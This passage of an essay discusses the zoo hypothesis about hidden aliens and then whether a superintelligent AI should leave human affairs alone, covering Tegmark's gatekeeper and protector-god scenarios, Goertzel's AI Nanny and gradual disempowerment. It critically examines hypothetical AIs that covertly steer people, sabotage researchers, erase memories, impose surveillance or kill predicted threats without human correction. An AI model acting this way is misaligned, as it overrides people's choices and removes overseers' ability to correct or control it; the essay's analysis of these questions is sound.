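If each of N civilizations independently has a 99% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99^N, or about 37% for 100 civilizations and 0.004% for 1,000. For 1,000 civilizations to have even a 50% chance of all keeping it, each would have to be about 99.93% reliable. The same arithmetic applies to time. A single civilization with a 99% chance of keeping its policy through any given million years has only about a 37% chance of keeping it for 100 million years.

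Building on a 1975 argument by Michael Hart, Wright and colleagues point out that many answers to Fermi's question describe how aliens typically behave, when the answer has to hold for every species. They call this mistake the "monocultural fallacy". Most aliens may dislike travel, or respect young cultures, but humans would notice the exceptions. Olaf Stapledon had seen the difficulty in *Star Maker*, where different races have different policies for the galaxy.

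The calculation assumes independence, which defenders of the zoo hypothesis can deny. If one power controls the region around Earth, only its policy matters. Barlow suggests that one civilization might explore the whole Galaxy before any other arose, or that several might divide it into zones with agreed boundaries, with Earth inside one of them. According to Barlow, the zone's owner could also keep others out, because a probe arriving at 1% of the speed of light must use a great deal of energy over a long period to slow down. The owner would see it coming and could disable it when it arrived short of fuel.

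Science-fiction writer James Cambias doubts that this would go smoothly. He says in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) that excluding other civilizations requires telling them to stay out, and that shooting at their ships may provoke them to shoot back. Border guards also cannot stop radio waves or starlight. A neighbor outside the zone could be visible from Earth even if it sent nothing here, so the owner would need very quiet neighbors or a very large zone. The neighbors would also change as stars drift past one another in their orbits around the Galaxy.

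Another difficulty is how long the rule must have lasted. Oxygen in the atmosphere has been a detectable sign of life on Earth for more than 2 billion years, so visitors could have come long before there were people. They would have had "no need to hide from dinosaurs", as *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019) puts it, and by now they would be all over the solar system in plain sight. The physicist Amri Wandel has suggested that aliens care only about technological societies, in which case they need to have hidden for a few thousand years at most. But that makes the dinosaur objection harder to answer, because earlier visitors would have had no reason to hide traces of their presence. Visitors who protected Earth from the beginning would have left no traces, but the rule would then have had to hold for billions of years.

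### Forgan's test

Civilizations might agree not to interfere because the oldest one taught the rest. In a 2011 paper, T. W. Hair calculated that the first civilization could have been alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years, long enough to meet each new civilization and pass on its customs. Each newcomer would then influence the next in a "chain of culture".

Forgan objected that Hair had considered when civilizations arise but not where. No influence travels faster than light, so a distant newcomer may develop its own ideas before the first message arrives. He tested each link in the chain with the formula

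H = c² × (time gap)² − (distance)²

where c is the speed of light and the time gap runs from the older civilization's first radio telescope, or its equivalent, to the younger one's. If H is positive, the older civilization's signal can arrive before the younger one is ready to listen. If H is negative, it arrives too late to shape the younger culture from the start. With time in years and distance in light-years, c equals 1. Two civilizations 10,000 light-years apart give these results:

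| Time gap | (Time gap)² | (Distance)² | H | When the signal arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 25 million | 100 million | −75 million | 5,000 years too late |
| 20,000 years | 400 million | 100 million | +300 million | 10,000 years early |

Forgan first built a toy model that scattered between 100 and 10,000 civilizations at random around a ring of the Galaxy that includes the Sun and gave each a random arrival time. He ran the model 10,000 times at each of five settings. H swung repeatedly between positive and negative, so the chain kept breaking. He then used 30 simulated galaxies with more realistic stars and planets. In the "Rare Earth" version, where complex life needs strict conditions and civilizations are few, all 30 had at least one broken link. In a more crowded version, H was negative almost throughout.

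However, the units are a problem. With distances in kiloparsecs (about 3,260 light-years each), Forgan equates an H of about 2,000 to a head start of roughly 50 million years. That is correct only if signals travel about one kiloparsec in a million years, but light travels about 307. If the simulations used the slower speed, they overstated how often links break. Light needs at most about 59,000 years to cross the toy model's ring, so a link can fail only when two successive civilizations arise within that time of each other. By a rough estimate, 10,000 civilizations spread over billions of years would still have hundreds of broken links, but 100 would usually have none. Forgan's conclusion therefore looks sound for a crowded galaxy but doubtful for a sparse one.

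The model also omits ways to bypass or repair a broken link. It compares each civilization only with the next to arise, although an older one might have reached the newcomer first. Forgan acknowledges that a very long-lived early civilization could repair the chain wherever it broke, but he thinks such a civilization is improbable. The model does not track regional groups that share a culture without including everyone. A positive H means only that a message could arrive in time, not that anyone would obey it. Forgan concludes that the zoo hypothesis is possible but "soft", meaning that it depends on special circumstances.

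His follow-up, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), counts the regional groups. The first civilization leads a group, and later ones join if its signal reaches their location before they emerge and the two civilizations overlap in time. Civilizations that don't join start their own groups. When civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average and arose within a few million years of one another, a population of more than 1,000 formed about three groups. When their arrivals were spread over hundreds of millions of years, nearly every civilization was on its own unless the population exceeded 300, because most had died out before the next appeared.

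With 500 civilizations, a single group formed only if they lasted at least 250,000 years on average. Overall, though, Forgan expects one "Galactic Club" only if all civilizations last much longer than a million years and arise close together in time, and he knows of no mechanism that would synchronize them across the Galaxy. He found that one ancient, long-lived civilization was not enough to unite the rest. Hair found the opposite effect of timing, with a long wait after the first civilization making unity more likely.

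These groups are only the starting point. The model treats the stars as stationary and cannot predict what separate groups would do when they met. They might negotiate a common rule, but Forgan thinks a rule covering the whole Galaxy would most likely be imposed, perhaps against the wishes of many subject to it. Earth could also lie inside the territory of one group committed to non-contact, much as Barlow proposes, but neighboring groups would have no obligation to respect that group's policy.

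### Can anyone test it?

Ball knew that his idea was hard to test. "The zoo hypothesis predicts that we shall never find them", he wrote in 1973, as quoted in Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015). He called it falsifiable but not confirmable. Finding aliens who had made no effort to hide would refute it, but continued silence is consistent with both the hypothesis and an empty galaxy. If a search for hidden aliens fails, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that they hide better than the search assumed.

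In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) compare belief in deliberate concealment to "an unknowable faith-based system" and set it aside. They study a testable version, in which small, undisguised probes, 1 to 10 meters across, sit in the solar system. If a region starts with a 50% chance of containing a probe, and a search of a fraction f of it finds nothing, the probability that it is empty becomes 1/(2 − f). They put this at 75% or more for Earth, at most about 65% for the Moon, and barely above 50% for Mars. The asteroid belt was almost unsearched. Each figure depends heavily on the assumed 50%, which no evidence supports. A search for undisguised probes also tests whether anyone is nearby, and provides little evidence about whether they are hiding.

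Another approach, proposed in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (De Magalhães, 2015), is to have ordinary radio and television stations broadcast an invitation for any alien watchers to reply. Watchers would presumably be following those broadcasts already, so the message would not reveal Earth to them. A reply would settle the question, but silence would not, because there might be nobody listening, or the watchers might have missed the message or decided to ignore it.

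Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) reviewed the rival explanations and concluded that the answer is "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing", meaning that technological civilizations are either deliberately hiding or extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy. They think further exploration could decide between these within half a century. Their conclusion depends on whether they were right to dismiss the alternatives, such as civilizations that spread slowly or die young. Crawford himself does not find the zoo hypothesis convincing. He argues that many civilizations would be unlikely to keep the same rule, so he leans toward rarity.

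In 2026, Crawford proposed looking for dust from alien civilizations. Any spacefaring civilization produces debris, and mining asteroids would produce a lot. Starlight would push the smallest specks, about a thousandth of a millimeter across, into interstellar space, and some would eventually drift into the solar system. Even aliens who had sealed off Earth might be unable to stop them. Specks of strange alloys, including some from civilizations that died out long ago, could have been collecting in lunar soil for billions of years.

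This avoids the problem of perfect hiding, because it does not depend on a mistake by the zookeepers. But extinct civilizations leave such dust too, so finding it would show only that someone had once built machines. A thorough search that found none would be more informative. It would be evidence against a long history of spacefaring in the galaxy, and so against the crowded galaxy that the zoo hypothesis is meant to explain. How thorough the search must be depends on how much debris a civilization makes and how much of it survives the journey, both of which are unknown.

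### What the watchers would have let happen

If aliens have been studying Earth for the past thousand years, they saw the Black Death, the Atlantic slave trade and two world wars, and did not intervene in any way that people noticed. The arguments about preventable harm that apply to a starship crew would apply to them too, and they would have less excuse, since they have had centuries to decide whether to act, compared with Picard's 38 hours at Boraal.

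The protective motive fits this record badly. It requires aliens who care enough about humans to organize a vast concealment for their benefit, but not enough to stop smallpox. A visible rescue would reveal them, but a civilization able to hide from every telescope could probably weaken a virus in secret. It may already have done so, which would place it in Ball's eighth category, dabbling, but historians could not distinguish such help from good luck.

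Curiosity explains the watchers' failure to intervene in human disasters better than kindness does, but it is harder to forgive. Watchers who wanted to study an undisturbed civilization would let a plague run its course, even though the people dying of it never agreed to be studied. Ball did not assume that the watchers were kind. He reasoned that if someone who could easily destroy us has not done so, we are either worth more to them alive or not much in their way.

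Nielsen takes a more generous view, expecting an older civilization to see its own past in human troubles and so neither fear nor despise us. But having lived through the same troubles would ordinarily be a reason to help. Nielsen also imagines visitors who arrive after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 has ended in nuclear war and find empty cities and silent highways. Watchers who let that happen in order to protect humanity's development would have lost what they were protecting. No recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone, so we cannot tell from history whether watchers would step in at the last moment. If they exist, nothing so far has been bad enough to make them reveal themselves.

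De Magalhães would include an explicit request for help in his broadcast. If watchers were later found to have ignored it, he writes, their failure to assist "will require some justification". Like Sarjenka's plea in "Pen Pals", a formal request would make silence harder to defend, though it wouldn't make the need any greater. Anyone following Earth's broadcasts would already have heard people pleading for help for about a century.

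## Whether a much more capable AI should leave human affairs alone

Ball's watchers keep out of human life. Other writers have imagined powerful machines that look after people whether or not they want it.

### Machines that look after people

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they put guarding first. They replace police officers and bank tellers, watch everything people do, and forbid anything dangerous. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after one of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he made sure that no human could misuse them. The same safeguard prevents him from stopping them, and they operate on him too when he tries.

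Williamson later traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother guarded him from its dangers by keeping him in a crib too long.

Five years before the story appeared, Isaac Asimov had written a law for fictional robots that forbids them to hurt people or, by failing to act, to let people get hurt. The clause about failing to act is nearly the opposite of Starfleet's rule. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a machine that must prevent all harm has a reason to stop them from doing almost anything, as the humanoids do.

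Two *Star Trek* episodes from 1967 feature machines that take care of a society. In "The Return of the Archons", a leader named Landru saved the planet Beta III from war 6,000 years ago, simplified its technology, and left behind a computer that still keeps the peace by controlling people's minds. In "The Apple", a machine called Vaal gives a small community food, good weather and lasting health. The villagers feed and obey it, have no children, and learn nothing new.

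Kirk convinces Landru that it has harmed its society by ending creativity and free will, and it destroys itself. He destroys Vaal by having the *Enterprise* fire on it. He believes Starfleet has a duty to interfere because these peoples' cultures are no longer "living, growing". A better reason is that the machines have taken away the people's power to change how they live, so Starfleet has little self-direction to respect. This reason is stronger on Beta III, where an underground movement is already resisting Landru, than in Vaal's village, where nobody asks for help and Spock objects that the arrangement works. Kirk also has a selfish motive each time, since both machines are dragging his ship out of orbit.

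Landru also has a prime directive, which is to preserve "the Body", the whole society, at all costs. Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated*, a critical essay on the episode, treats this as a deliberate mirror of Starfleet's rule and a possible warning against following any order blindly, though it finds the story too muddled to have one clear message. The two rules do resemble each other, because either can be obeyed to the letter while the people it protects suffer. Landru preserved the Body by taking away its members' ability to think for themselves, and Picard was prepared to let all the Boraalans die rather than interfere with their natural development.

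### How much the AI may do

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible futures after advanced AI arrives. In four of them, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual abilities) holds power over people without wiping them out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a caretaker with a time limit in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* The last column below is partly inference, because Tegmark describes what each AI can do more fully than how anyone might correct it.

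| Design | What it prevents | What it allows | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Rival superintelligences | War, great suffering, even human extinction | Nobody, because its goal is permanent and it blocks any rival |
| Protector god | Many disasters, through secret nudges | Suffering that it could not prevent without revealing itself | Nobody, because people are unsure it exists |
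| Benevolent dictator | Poverty, disease and nearly all crime | A choice among approved ways of life, many of which come to feel pointless | Nobody, because a challenge would be suicidal |
| Zookeeper | The loss of the last humans | Lives that feel like captivity | Nobody |
| AI Nanny | Disease, scarcity, involuntary death and dangerous inventions | Worldwide surveillance for up to 200 years | People may argue that it has misread its goals, but it decides whether they are right |

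Tegmark's gatekeeper comes closest to the Prime Directive, since its goal is to interfere as little as necessary to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. Even this narrow goal can make it very intrusive, because it has to monitor all relevant research. Tegmark suggests that it might spread ideas that discourage such work, then distract the researchers, sabotage their projects, and finally erase their memories.

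The protector god tries to make people happier while preserving their feeling of being in control. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who let some German submarine attacks go ahead so that the enemy would not learn they had broken the code. The AI, however, would be letting people die to keep its secret from the people it was supposed to help, not from an enemy.

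*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes a zookeeper scenario in which an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, "who feel treated like zoo animals and ...". In one version, the designers of a friendly AI tell it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It confines them to what Tegmark calls a "happiness factory", with virtual reality and drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for something else.

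Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to delay the Singularity, a runaway advance in AI and other technology, until people understood how to make it go well. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets small groups do ever more damage, and that governments cannot keep up. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would control surveillance systems and a large force of robots. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

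That inhibition is the most interesting part of the design, because it rules out much of what the gatekeeper does in secret. But the Nanny predicts what people would oppose instead of holding a vote, and a small group like the Awá would have no protection if most of humanity did not mind what happened to them. The time limit is also weaker than it sounds, because the Nanny eventually hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's 2012 journal article, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever, although his earlier essay calls a permanent limit on technology undesirable.

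According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the same problems as making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is easier because it does not have to keep its goals intact while making itself vastly smarter. That would remove one serious problem, but people would still have to state the goals correctly. He admits that there is no perfect way to do this, and that if the Nanny were told to consider whether it had misread its instructions, it might misread that instruction too.

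### Help that leaves people something to do

Suppose that a caretaker did have good goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that it could still help too much. He imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it hands you $250 and leaves. You seem to have earned nearly all of the money yourself. But if the AI had foreseen that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Compare this with an AI that gives you a million dollars whatever you do:

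| The AI's policy | You do nothing | You earn $999,750 | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring your total up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |

The larger gift interferes less, in the sense that your choices still affect how things turn out. Yudkowsky concludes that people can reasonably want not to be "optimized too hard" by someone else, and that they want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do. The protector god doesn't satisfy that wish, because it offers only the feeling of control.

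He suggests that an AI might instead improve the basic rules of the world, then keep them stable and simple enough for people to use. People could learn how these rules work and build accordingly, as they do with gravity when they design airplanes. This would avoid constant meddling, but changing the rules everyone lives by is itself an enormous intervention, and somebody has to choose the new rules. The argument is also stronger for careers than for catastrophes. A guarantee that nobody will die of malaria makes people's own efforts against it matter less, but hardly anyone would refuse the guarantee for that reason.

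### An AI cannot stay in orbit

The philosopher Richard Cocks explicitly applies the Prime Directive to superintelligence in VoegelinView's *Artificial Super Intelligence and the AI Apocalypse*. He argues that an AI with superior wisdom would choose to follow such a rule, because people learn from their own mistakes and lose initiative when others decide for them. He compares humanity to a 20-year-old who has to leave home, pay bills and have his heart broken. He also notes that Māori who obtained muskets soon used them against other Māori.

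These are good reasons for an AI not to run people's lives or hand out weapons, but they do not show that it would hold back. Cocks assumes for the sake of argument that the AI is wise as well as clever, but he also says that human moral reasoning depends on emotions and that nobody knows how a computer could have them. That gives readers little reason to expect an AI to be wise. Even a wise AI might intervene in an emergency, just as parents who let a grown child make mistakes will usually still call an ambulance.

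A more basic difference from Starfleet is that an AI comes from the society it affects, while a starship can fly away and leave a planet as it was. People build the AI, pay for it and ask it for help, and its answers already influence what they buy, study and believe. Refusing to answer would affect them too. Non-interference for an AI therefore has to mean limits on how it influences people, such as acting on request, not steering them covertly, and keeping their choices reversible.

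Each limit on an AI's intervention needs some interpretation. Fulfilling one person's request can harm another, so a request alone does not justify intervening. Every useful answer influences somebody, so a ban on covert steering has to target influence that would stop working if the person understood it. An AI that tries to preserve meaningful choices must decide which choices are meaningful, and that is itself a value judgment. A preference for reversible outcomes supports caution about remaking institutions, but it also supports saving lives, because death cannot be reversed.

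Even an AI that only acts on request could leave people with little control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that this could happen without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and those who notice have less power to object. People may ask for each step, as when a company replaces its staff with AI or a voter lets an AI choose a candidate. The argument is a forecast, and laws or public ownership might keep institutions responsive.

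OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, addresses part of this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 names human agency as one of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening "people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Under the new version, models should also cooperate when people monitor, correct or shut them down, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). All four of Tegmark's designs lack that kind of correction.

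Unlike the Prime Directive, the Spec makes helping a model's ordinary job. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Human agency is therefore a guide to how a model should help, not a reason to stay away. OpenAI sets the outer limits on it, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both.

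It is unclear how much the new value will change in practice. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the Spec's philosophy much like that of the previous version and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. It is often difficult to decide whether to protect people from a decision they have made freely.

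### If the AI could have saved them

If an AI could stop a pandemic but did nothing because nobody had asked it to, many people would say that it shared the blame for the deaths, or that its builders did if they had trained it to stand by. Tegmark comes close to this view when he counts preventable suffering as a flaw in the "protector god" scenario and objects that the "gatekeeper" AI would let humanity go extinct.

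He also gives a reason to think that leaving people alone is dangerous. He considers it highly unlikely that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is as low as one in a thousand. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one such war would be about 10% over a century (1 − 0.999^100) and more than 99.99% over 10,000 years. The one-in-a-thousand figure is his judgment, not a measurement, but a small yearly risk adds up, and an AI that never interfered would leave it in place.

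Silence about a danger is harder for an AI to justify than for Picard. Starfleet crews keep silent partly because a warning would reveal that they exist. An AI doesn't have that excuse, because people already know about AI. If it knew a pandemic was coming, it could warn them, show its evidence and offer to help, and they could still decide for themselves.

A warning is not enough when there are only minutes to act. Tegmark's examples of what a protector god might do include two very different interventions. It might stop an accidental nuclear war, which would override nobody's considered choice because nobody meant to start one. Or it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, once it understood his intentions. That would have been a secret execution for crimes he had not yet committed, based on a prediction nobody else could check. It might have saved millions of lives, but an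 AI with permission to do this could kill anyone it judged dangerous enough.

People could decide in advance how an AI should respond to some emergencies, much as a building's owner installs sprinklers that turn on automatically. They could authorize it to block an accidental launch, require it to report immediately what it had done, and let the authority expire unless they renewed it. But no institution can now give that authorization on behalf of all humanity. Goertzel concedes that setting up his Nanny would require either the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they do today or one party to act without asking everyone else.
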